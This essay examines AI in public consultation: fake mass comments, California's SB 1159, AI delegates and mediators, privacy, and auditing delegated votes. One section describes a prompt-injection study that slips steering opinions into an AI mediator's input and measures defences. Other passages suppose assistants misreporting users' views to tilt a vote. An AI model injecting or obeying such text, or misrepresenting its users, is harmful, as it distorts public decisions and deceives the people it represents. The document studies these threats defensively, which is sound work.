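In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against rules to phase down gas heaters after receiving more than 20,000 emails opposing them. Most items on its agenda get fewer than ten comments. A consultant had hired CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform, to generate the emails. Staff contacted 172 of the people named as senders. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the emails.

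A sample of five is too small to estimate the total number of fakes from the three found. Even if the five were chosen at random, the share of fakes could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. It is also unclear whether AI wrote any of the emails, since CiviClick's chief executive denies using it in this campaign. Insiders thought the emails almost certainly influenced the board, but Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* describes other pressures, including a federal prosecutor's threat to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. The case mainly shows that a public body can receive 20,000 messages and have no way to find out who sent them.

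In the San Francisco Bay Area, a watchdog group obtained 85 emails that another platform, Speak4, had sent to air regulators. The San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least ten used people's names without consent, according to the Sierra Club (2026), an environmental group that wants an investigation. In Washington State, organisers counted 37,824 extra sign-ins against a tax on the rich, many under names that someone had entered 50 to 100 times. Techdirt's *37,000 Fake AI Comments Mysteriously Oppose Washington State's Effort* attributes these to AI, but a simple script could have repeated the names, and a language model would be more useful for making thousands of comments look different.

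Some public processes don't seem to have this problem. Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* ran 144 comments from two recent FCC proceedings through an AI detector, which rated 131 as fully human and two as fully AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, and these technical proceedings attracted mostly companies and advocacy groups. People have more to gain from faking participation where officials or journalists pay attention to the totals.

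Those totals can be wrong even without fake people. News outlets reported 500,000 comments on a 2026 proposal about federal grants. Present of Coding's *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* argues that the true number was probably closer to the roughly 50,000 the government had posted, because the official website's counter is easy to inflate.

### What SB 1159 does

California responded with Senate Bill 1159, which Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced in February 2026. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records votes of 74–0 in the Assembly and 37–0 in the Senate. The governor signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and it should take effect on 1 January 2027.

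*California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes SB 1159 as requiring public comments at local meetings to come from real people. The law's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), is broader. AI systems no longer count as a "person" or a "member of the public" under seven state laws on subjects such as public records, open meetings and environmental review. The law also forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to falsely represent that a human took part in a government process. But people may use AI for their own participation if its volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person".

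That exception was a late addition. The June analysis *SB 1159* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, proposed it so that the law would not stop people, including those with disabilities, from using AI to take part. The analysis also noted that no agency was treating AI systems as people, so the new definition's effect was unclear. The ban on false representation is probably more useful.

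Even that ban has gaps, because the section that creates it names no penalty and covers only fakes made with AI. Someone who typed Viktor's name under a letter by hand would not break it, although other laws might apply. If CiviClick's denial is true, the South Coast emails would not have broken it either.

Enforcement will be difficult. The law lets agencies use detection tools that AI companies must provide, but the committee says these are for audio, images and video. They might expose a fake speaker on a video call but would be little help with an email. Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill partly because officials would have to pry into people's identities to judge who was human, whereas Californians can currently comment at local meetings under an alias. The First Amendment Coalition also feared that an agency could ignore an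 inconvenient person by labeling her an AI. *California Sees Ways AI Can Support Policymaking* (Weinberg, 2026) supports the law but agrees that verifying comments at scale is a practical challenge.

### Who approved a comment, rather than who wrote it

The *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require federal agencies to verify, as far as possible, that a human submitted each electronic comment. Agencies would label mass campaigns and could publish one sample letter with the number of copies received. Each agency would also need a policy on "computer-generated" comments, defined as those whose substance comes primarily from software. A House committee approved the bill by 24 to 19 in July 2026, according to LegiScan's *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026).

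Grouping identical letters makes sense, but the definition of computer-generated comments could cause trouble for Ines. If her assistant turns her three rough notes into a full page, an official would have to decide whether the substance came from her or from the software.

There are good reasons to allow AI-assisted comments. In *Whose voice counts?*, Arsenault and Kreps (2026) had people write mock comments on a policy proposal with or without a language model. Reviewers rated the assisted comments higher regardless of the writer's education, and participants found them easier to write. A ban on AI-written text would take this help away from people who can't hire a lawyer. However, participants didn't report understanding the policy any better, so a polished comment is weak evidence that its sender knows the subject.

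The rental city could instead ask whether an eligible person saw the final text and agreed to submit it. Ines's page would count, and so would a form letter that Viktor had read and signed. A letter he never saw would not count, even if a human wrote every word. If Ines's delegate submits a comment under her standing instructions, the city should label it as the delegate's, because she approved the delegate but not the text.

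The city would need to get this approval when a resident submits a comment, for example by sending a code to their registered address or phone. South Coast asked afterwards and heard back from fewer than 3% of the people it contacted. A confirmation step would lose some genuine comments, so residents should also be able to confirm at a library or by telephone.

### Text that misleads a mediator

A real resident can also manipulate the result through prompt injection, which means writing an opinion that an AI mediator treats as an instruction. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the participants' opinions as one stream of text and can confuse the two.

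Gudiño-Rosero tested this with opinions from the UK experiments on the Habermas Machine. For 62 policy questions, the researchers took groups of about five people and replaced one person's opinion with a text meant to push the group's statement towards a particular answer. Seven small or inexpensive models then wrote statements with and without the attack, and a classifier labelled each statement as agreeing, disagreeing or ambiguous. The researchers counted only cases where the statement written without the attack matched the group's majority.

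Evenly divided groups were the most vulnerable, probably because a clear majority gives the model stronger evidence of the group's position. Attacks in favour of a policy moved 79% of the originally ambiguous statements to agreement, compared with 58% of those that had disagreed. Attacks against a policy moved 49% of the ambiguous statements to disagreement, compared with 35% of those that had agreed. For nearly all the models, attacks also succeeded more often when they favoured the positions of right-wing unionist parties than those of left-wing pro-independence parties.

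The researchers then added three defences to one of the models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how often an attack changed the statement's position as they added each one.

| Defences | Statements that changed |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A detector deletes suspicious texts | 47.7% |
| Software also reduces each opinion to a position and a list of reasons | 41.6% |
| The model also learns to count the positions before it writes | 20.2% |

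The detector caught over 99% of the attacks and deleted no genuine opinions, but it helped only a little. The model was bad at counting the remaining opinions, which is probably why training it to count helped the most.

The full set of defences also changed about 15% of statements when there was no attack. Suppose a city runs 1,000 groups and attackers get into ten. The defences would save about four of those ten statements but change roughly 150 of the others. Some of those changes may be corrections, but a city that expected few attacks could easily do more harm than good by using them.

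Counting positions also makes the mediator follow the majority, when it should look for wording that both sides accept. Reducing opinions to lists could lose conditions such as Viktor's phone number. Gudiño-Rosero adds that attackers can study any published detector and learn to avoid it. Current large models may resist these attacks better than the small ones in the study, but attackers can use better models too.

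Limiting what a successful attack can achieve seems safer. Gudiño-Rosero suggests building statements up from local groups and letting participants choose between summaries. In the rental city, an attacker at one of 100 tables could spoil that table's statement, but the other members would see it and could vote it down.

### Comparing the defences

No single defence covers all five threats, and most of them impose costs on honest residents.

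| Defence | What it stops | What gets past it | Cost to honest residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Invented people and many stolen names | Residents who lend their accounts | Links names to opinions and excludes people without documents |
| Proof of personhood | One person with many accounts | Rented or stolen credentials | People must enrol, and may lose the credential |
| Random selection | Campaigns that rely on numbers | Pressure on those selected | Most people are left out of that count |
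| Limits on input | Flooding by one participant | Many accounts, if nobody checks identity | Less room for complicated views |
| Open logs | Stolen names and unexplained changes | Fakes that nobody looks up | Landlords and employers can read the entries |
| Choice of providers | One company's tilt | Faults that all the models share | Residents have to compare products |

Proof of personhood means showing that you are one distinct human being without showing which one. The clerk could check Ines's identity and address once and put a digital credential on her phone. The credential would give her a single code name for each consultation, different from her code names in the others. If she commented twice on rentals, the city would know that both comments came from one resident, but not which one. It also couldn't link her comments on rentals to those on parking. This protects her privacy much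 better than a list of names, as long as the clerk can't match credentials to code names. But it wouldn't stop her from selling the use of her phone, and a worldwide version that didn't check addresses would let in people from other cities.

Random selection is the best protection when the council wants to know how many people hold a view. If a campaign adds 2,000 fake comments to 300 real ones, 87% of the comments are fake. A random sample of 100 names from the voter roll would contain none of the invented people unless the campaign had also corrupted the roll. However, the roll may not include tenants who have just moved in, and people who accept an invitation to take part may differ from those who refuse.

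Everyone else can still contribute reasons. Stuart Shapiro, a former official at the US president's budget office, points out in Stat News' *Flood of comments on White House grantmaking overhaul is largely negative* (2026) that comment periods are "not a vote". If the council treats 20,000 copies of an argument as one argument, people have much less reason to fake them. The South Coast vote suggests that officials find this hard in practice.

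The Bay Area emails went privately to board members and were discovered only through the watchdog group's public records request. With an open log, the people named in the emails could have found the fakes themselves. The rental city could publish comments under code names and let each resident look up anything submitted in her name. Ballots need more secrecy, so a receipt should let Ines check that the city counted her ballot without letting her prove to others how she voted.

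None of these checks on participants would reveal a provider whose assistants favour one side. Suppose 520 residents support licences and 480 oppose them, and one company supplies assistants to 600 of the residents. If its assistants misreport just 30 supporters as opponents, licences lose by 490 to 510. To detect this, the city could ask a random sample of each provider's users for their own answers and compare them with what their assistants submitted. Differences that mostly favour one side would suggest bias, since honest mistakes should go in both directions. Small samples would reveal only a large bias, so the city should also require providers to record changes to their models and instructions.

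Switching providers is a real choice only if Ines can take her record with her. Otherwise she would have to start again with an assistant that had no information about her.

### The danger of storing everyone's views

An assistant needs a lot of information about Ines to represent her well. Its record might include her opinion of her landlord, her working hours and how she would vote. If a company keeps such records for the whole city, a thief or a future government could get them all at once.

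One of the firms behind the false FCC comments used personal details stolen in a data breach, according to Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*. A stolen assistant record would be worse than a stolen address, because someone could use it to write a comment that sounded like Ines and matched what she had said before. Someone with a copy of her digital twin could also test hundreds of arguments on it and then send her the most effective one.

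Keeping the record on her own phone would force a thief to break into phones one at a time. It would also protect her if the provider went bankrupt or changed owners. But a model small enough to run on a phone may represent her less well, and sending her record to a larger model elsewhere would remove much of the protection. A controlling partner could also read everything on an unlocked phone.

Encryption protects the record while software stores or sends it, but a language model ordinarily has to work on readable text. For simple votes, the city can avoid collecting readable answers. Suppose support counts as 1 and opposition as 0. Ines's phone splits her 1 into two numbers that look random, such as 7,310 and 2,691, and sends each to a different organisation. The two numbers add up to 10,001, and the system keeps only the last four digits, 0001. Each organisation adds up the numbers it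 receives from all 1,000 residents. When the organisations add their totals together, the last four digits of the sum give the number of supporters.

Neither organisation can tell how Ines voted unless they work together. The system still needs a way to reject a vote from a cheat who submits 50 instead of 1, and it can't protect Ines if the software on her phone is spying on her. It also can't keep what people write in a debate private, because the mediator has to read it.

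The simplest protection is to store less data. Once the ordinance is in force, the assistant could delete Ines's interview about rentals and keep only the answers she wants it to reuse. Deletion makes later audits harder, so the city should decide in advance how long people have to challenge what an assistant said for them.

### Unequal assistants and public provision

Even with perfect security, the owner of six flats could pay for a better assistant than Ines has. A stronger model could find loopholes in the draft, and wordier delegates have gained more influence in experiments. The owner's assistant could also work on the ordinance all week, while Ines's free one stopped after a few questions.

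In Arsenault and Kreps's experiment, AI help raised ratings at every level of education without favouring any. This is encouraging, because it could bring more people's comments up to a standard that officials take seriously, but it could do so without closing the gap between education levels. The experiment also didn't test what happens when richer people have better models.

If residents need an assistant to take part on equal terms, the city has much the same reason to pay for one as it has to pay for polling stations. It could offer everyone a capable model with the same usage allowance, and provide help at the library for people without a suitable phone. Gudiño-Rosero recommends open-source, state-controlled models for real deployments, partly because a model's training data may be biased or out of date.

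State control creates a conflict of interest, because the council would supply the assistant that explains the council's own proposals. Any bias towards the council's draft would reach everyone who used the free service. Open-source software would help outsiders look for bias, but they would also need to check that the city was running the published version. An independent body could run the service, as in some legal aid systems, or the city could give residents a voucher for any provider that met its standards for privacy and accuracy. Vouchers would spread the risk of bias across several companies, but residents with little time might choose the most heavily advertised one.

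A publicly provided assistant sets a minimum, but the owner could still buy a better one. The city can't control what people use at home, but it can limit the advantage by giving every delegate the same space and having a human drafter answer residents' questions for free. It should also let people take part without an assistant, by speaking to a clerk or sending a handwritten letter, and count their submissions the same way.

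## Checking whether the law matches what people wanted

Even if every participant is real and every assistant is honest, the ordinance may still differ from what residents wanted. Political scientists compare laws with public opinion in two ways. Responsiveness means that policy moves when opinion moves, and congruence means that policy matches opinion. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, gives the usual equation for responsiveness:

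policy = α + β × preference + *e*

Here β is how far policy moves when people's preference changes by one unit, α is a fixed amount that doesn't depend on their preference, and *e* covers everything else. Responsiveness depends on β. Under a strict definition, congruence requires β to be 1 and α to be 0, so that people get exactly what they want.

Suppose the limit that the median resident wants falls from 90 nights to 30 over three years.

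| Year | Median resident wants | A responsive council allows | A council that never changes the limit allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 150 | 60 |
| 2 | 60 | 120 | 60 |
| 3 | 30 | 90 | 60 |

The responsive council (β = 1, α = 60) follows every change in opinion but always allows 60 more nights than people want. The unchanging council (β = 0, α = 60) ignores opinion, but its limit exactly matches what people want in the second year.

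US minimum wages look more like the responsive council. In *Responsiveness without Representation*, Simonovits, Guess and Nagler (2019) compared the minimum wage people wanted, in dollars, with the one their state had. States where people wanted a higher minimum tended to have one, but it was still lower than they wanted. The gap was $2.56 in most states and $0.90 smaller in states where citizens can put laws on the ballot, according to the study's figures as quoted in the Concord Monitor. Ballot measures may have narrowed the gap, although the states that allow them could differ in other ways.

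### Whose preferences US policy follows

A law can match what the average resident wants even if some residents have more influence than others. The best-known study of this is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. It covers 1,779 proposed policy changes that national surveys asked about between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, Gilens and Page estimated support among middle-income people (the 50th percentile) and affluent people (the 90th percentile), recorded the positions of 43 interest groups, and checked whether the change happened within four years.

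Gilens and Page found that middle-income support, analyzed on its own, predicted policy with a coefficient of 0.64 (zero would mean no relationship). When they added the affluent and interest groups to the analysis, the middle-income coefficient fell to 0.03, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. They concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence, and mostly get what they want when affluent people want it too.

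Critics dispute how much the data can show, because the two income groups rarely disagreed. Their levels of support had a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean they always rose and fell together. Average opinion in the two groups was on opposite sides in only 185 cases, and middle-income people got their preferred outcome in 47% of those. This nearly even split doesn't prove equal influence, because middle-income people were more likely to prefer no change in these cases, and most proposed changes fail anyway.

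In earlier work, Gilens tried to avoid this problem by studying only the policies on which two groups' support differed by more than ten points. Enns argues that this choice distorts the results. The invented figures below show how, on the assumption that proposals pass more easily when richer residents like them more than poorer residents do.

| Support among poorer residents | Chance of passing if richer residents like it more | Chance of passing if richer residents like it less | All proposals |
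|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35% | No such proposals | 35% |
| 50% | 45% | 25% | 35% |
| 70% | No such proposals | 35% | 35% |

For both kinds of proposal, 20 points more support from poorer residents raises the chance of passing by 10 points. When an analyst combines the two kinds, that support appears to make no difference. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. When Enns corrected for it in Gilens's data, the coefficient for low-income people (the 10th percentile) rose from 0.02 to 0.33, and the coefficient for affluent people fell from 0.46 to 0.31.

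Enns does not conclude that rich and poor have equal influence. In a simulation where the government ignored low-income people completely, the corrected method still gave them a coefficient of 0.31, because their preferences were so similar to those of the affluent. Enns also found that the method Gilens and Page used in 2014 gives different results depending on how much survey error the researcher assumes. So researchers can't tell from these data whose preferences mattered. Nor can they learn anything about billionaires, because the data represent the affluent by people at the 90th percentile of income, where a family earned about $155,000 in 2022, roughly the pay of two teachers in Bakersfield, California.

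The rental city could learn more than these studies showed. It can record what each group asked for and what happened to each request, so it wouldn't have to infer influence from correlations alone.

### What an AI-assisted process has to beat

Earlier research found that policies match majority opinion about half the time, a rough baseline that is no better than flipping a coin on yes-or-no questions. Matsusaka (2025), in *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, compared 4,192 votes by US state legislators on 33 laws with the results of referendums on the same laws in their districts. The legislators voted with the district's majority 66% of the time. Citizens had challenged all of these laws, so agreement is probably higher for ordinary legislation.

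When a legislator's ideology conflicted with opinion in the district, the legislator followed ideology 72% of the time. Competitive elections, term limits and media attention had no reliable effect. Matsusaka cites research in which some legislators changed their votes after seeing evidence of what constituents wanted, so an accurate count could help a councillor who has misjudged opinion. It would probably do less to sway one who disagrees with residents.

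A single ordinance can't show that the city has beaten this baseline. Suppose that over several years, 32 of 40 AI-assisted decisions match majority opinion. That is 80%, with a margin of error of about 12 points, so the low end of the range is well above half but only just above 66%. The questions may also have been easier than the ones in the research. A fairer test would choose at random which questions go through assistants and measure opinion the same way on all of them.

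### Re-asking the residents

An audit of the rental ordinance should start by checking the answers AI delegates gave on residents' behalf. Suppose delegates answered for all 1,000 residents in an advisory vote on licences, which came out 520 to 480 in favour. An independent auditor picks 200 residents at random, asks each the same question, and only then shows them what their delegate answered. If they saw the delegate's answer first, some would agree with it for that reason alone. The auditor can't rely on complaints because, as Habermolt found, users rarely correct their delegates.

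Of the 200 residents, 170 confirm the answer. The delegates' accuracy is therefore 85%, with a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.05

or about 5 points either way. Across the city, delegates probably got between 100 and 200 residents wrong.

Some of these mismatches may not be the delegates' fault, because people often answer the same question differently two weeks later. The auditor should question people soon after the vote, and ask some of the 200 people again a week later to see how often their answers change.

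The direction of the errors matters more than their number, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If the errors across the city favoured licences by a net 20, the true result would be a 500–500 tie, and a larger net error in that direction would reverse the outcome.

Suppose 20 of the 30 mismatches are opponents recorded as supporters, and the other ten are supporters recorded as opponents. The net error is ten people in the sample of 200, or about 50 in the whole city, which suggests that licences really lost by 470 to 530. But the margin of error on that 50 is also about 50, so the true net error could be anywhere from zero to 100.

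The city therefore doesn't know which side won. It wouldn't have known even if the errors in the sample had balanced perfectly, because the margin of error would still have been about 50. To reduce that to 20, the auditor would have to ask roughly 590 residents, so the city might as well ask everyone.

The council should set the result aside, publish the audit, and hold a direct vote on this question, without delegates. The direct vote could also be very close, but if 380 of 700 voters support licences, that majority will come from choices residents made themselves.

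If the delegates had reported 700 to 300, the city could have kept the result, since even a net error of 100 would not reverse it. As a general rule, the city could accept a delegated vote only if the largest plausible net error would not change the winner. It should still correct the records of the people whose delegates were wrong.

### Errors that fall on one group

The auditor should next check whether the delegates served some residents worse than others. These are the same 200 answers, split into renters and non-renters.

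| Residents | Checked | Confirmed | Opponents recorded as supporters | Supporters recorded as opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants | 80 | 62 (78%) | 14 | 4 |
| Everyone else | 120 | 108 (90%) | 6 | 6 |

The gap in accuracy is about 12 points, with a margin of error of about 11, so it is probably real. The direction of the tenants' errors suggests that the delegates may have assumed tenants want licences, although some, like the cleaner, earn money from visitor flats. Other groups could have similar problems, given the uneven accuracy that Peng and colleagues found in digital twins.

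A random sample may contain too few people from a small group to estimate that group's error rate. If only ten of the 200 speak limited English, the auditor should question more people who do, then give the extra answers less weight when calculating accuracy for the whole city.

If the delegates keep misrepresenting tenants' views on licences, the city should switch the delegates off for everyone on that question. Switching them off only for tenants would leave tenants with more work than owners.

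### Tracing each clause

Even accurate answers can fail to reach the final text. In Reboot Democracy, Noveck proposes standards for AI-assisted listening that include traceability and contestability. For the rental ordinance, traceability would mean a public record of where each clause came from, like this invented example.

| Clause | Source | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 90 nights | A statement that 780 residents endorsed | Whether they endorsed the same number and definition |
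| Exception for nights when the host is home | Comments from 41 residents | Whether the comments support an exception this broad |
| Fine of twice the price of the night | The drafter | Whether the council knew that residents hadn't asked for it |
| Booking websites must report nights let | A councillor's amendment | Whether the councillor published a reason |

The auditor should also trace in the other direction, picking 50 comments at random and finding out what happened to each. Viktor's request for a night-time phone number might have become a clause, or the council might have rejected it and given a reason. If a summary left it out, checking the finished clauses would never reveal that.

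AI can suggest which comments match which clauses, but people should check a sample of the matches. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* reports that AI judges agree only weakly with human judges when evaluating summaries of public input. Viktor should also be able to contest the record, and someone other than the drafter should decide whether he is right.

### Asking people about the final text

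Before the ordinance takes effect, the auditor should ask a new random sample of people whether they prefer it to having no rule, and to the main alternative. The auditor should show them the exact text because, according to Matsusaka, opinion polls usually describe the general idea of a law and can leave out details that matter to voters. The survey should also follow a public debate, since Matsusaka finds that early polls on ballot measures are poor predictors of the final vote.

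People in the sample should therefore get the text of the ordinance, the best arguments on each side and some worked examples. The hypothetical cases that residents judged during drafting would work well as examples.

The auditor should also ask how many nights people want to allow. If the median answer is 75 and the ordinance allows 90, the ordinance is 15 nights too loose, even if a large majority prefers it to no rule.

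The auditor should ask residents again after the law has been in force for a year, and compare their answers with records of nights let, fines and rents. Residents might be unhappy with the law for very different reasons.

| Finding after a year | Likely problem | What the council could do |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts let homes for 140 nights and nobody fines them | Weak enforcement | Get booking records and inspect more homes |
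| Hosts keep to 90 nights but rents still rise | The limit doesn't have the effect residents expected | Show residents the evidence and ask what they want now |
| Hosts keep to 90 nights but most residents now want 120 | Opinion has changed | Review the limit |

Only the last finding is a reason to raise the limit straight away. If the council raised it because enforcement was weak, it would move the law further from what residents wanted.

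### Existing tests and standards

The city could use existing tests to screen models before letting them represent anyone. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* checks how well a model predicts the views of demographic groups. The model gets a description of a group, such as urban American women aged 18 to 25, and the group's real answers to some questions. It then predicts what share of the group will choose each answer to a new question. The framework compares these predictions with real answers from the organisation's international surveys on AI. It also tests whether the model improves when given new information about a group and whether it is equally accurate for different populations.

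A personal delegate needs a different test, because a model can correctly predict what share of a group holds each view and still misrepresent individual members. DAPLab's *Twin-2K-500* (2025) tests predictions for individuals, using more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions. It also measures whether the simulated people, called twins, differ from one another as much as real people do. Neither test covers the rental ordinance, so the city would still need its own sample even if a model scored well on both.

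*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) focuses more on who controls a simulation. Under its three conditions, policymakers should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral findings, simulate people without their participation, or use simulations without accountability. Before anyone builds the model, the people concerned must help choose what it tests and which outcomes it measures. Whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation, and those affected need a formal way to contest it.

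An accurate simulation can also be dangerous, which is one reason for these conditions. Luo and colleagues point out that a model of how immigrants behave could help a government design better services or plan deportations. In the rental city, a model built to predict tenants' votes could also help landlords work out how large a rent increase each tenant would tolerate.

They also want developers to publish reports on who built a simulation, how they validated it, who should interpret it and how well it has worked in practice. These reports could prevent old errors from spreading. If the 520–480 result stayed in the council's files without the audit, someone might use it next year to calibrate another model.

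Luo and colleagues would say a model has failed whenever it differs from a community's own account of its experience. That is a good standard for what residents want, but it is too strict for some questions of fact, such as how many flats in the city host visitors, because residents could easily be wrong about them.

### Which preference counts

Ines changes her mind twice about the limit, and she is sincere each time. In March, she wants 60 nights. In May, after hearing from the cleaner, she wants 90. The council votes in June. A year later, she wants 60 again because visitors have filled the flat next door all summer.

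For the June vote, the city should count the last view she gave before the deadline. Counting her March answer would ignore what she learned from the debate, and if a later change of mind could undo the vote, no decision would be final. When the auditor asks her again, a dated record of her answers can help show whether her delegate made a mistake or she changed her mind.

Judging the law is harder. Matsusaka considers citizens represented if their legislator votes as they would have "if they were informed about the law". This standard is attractive because Ines knew nothing about the cleaner's income in March, but it lets anyone claim that the public would agree with them if it knew more. The city can avoid guessing by informing a random sample of residents and asking what they think.

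The auditor needs to be more cautious about views that people form after the law takes effect. Residents might get used to almost any limit, so high approval after a year wouldn't prove that the process had worked. Low approval might only mean that they had learned what living with a 90-night limit is like. The auditor needs their earlier answers for comparison.

The council should not change the law every time opinion shifts, because hosts need to plan their bookings. It could review the ordinance every two years, or sooner if two surveys six months apart both show a clear majority for the same change. The law would respond more slowly to lasting changes of opinion, but the city would be protected from brief swings after a noisy summer or a persuasive campaign. Since much of the effect of AI persuasion seems to fade within a month, a campaign would have to keep working for six months to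 influence both surveys.
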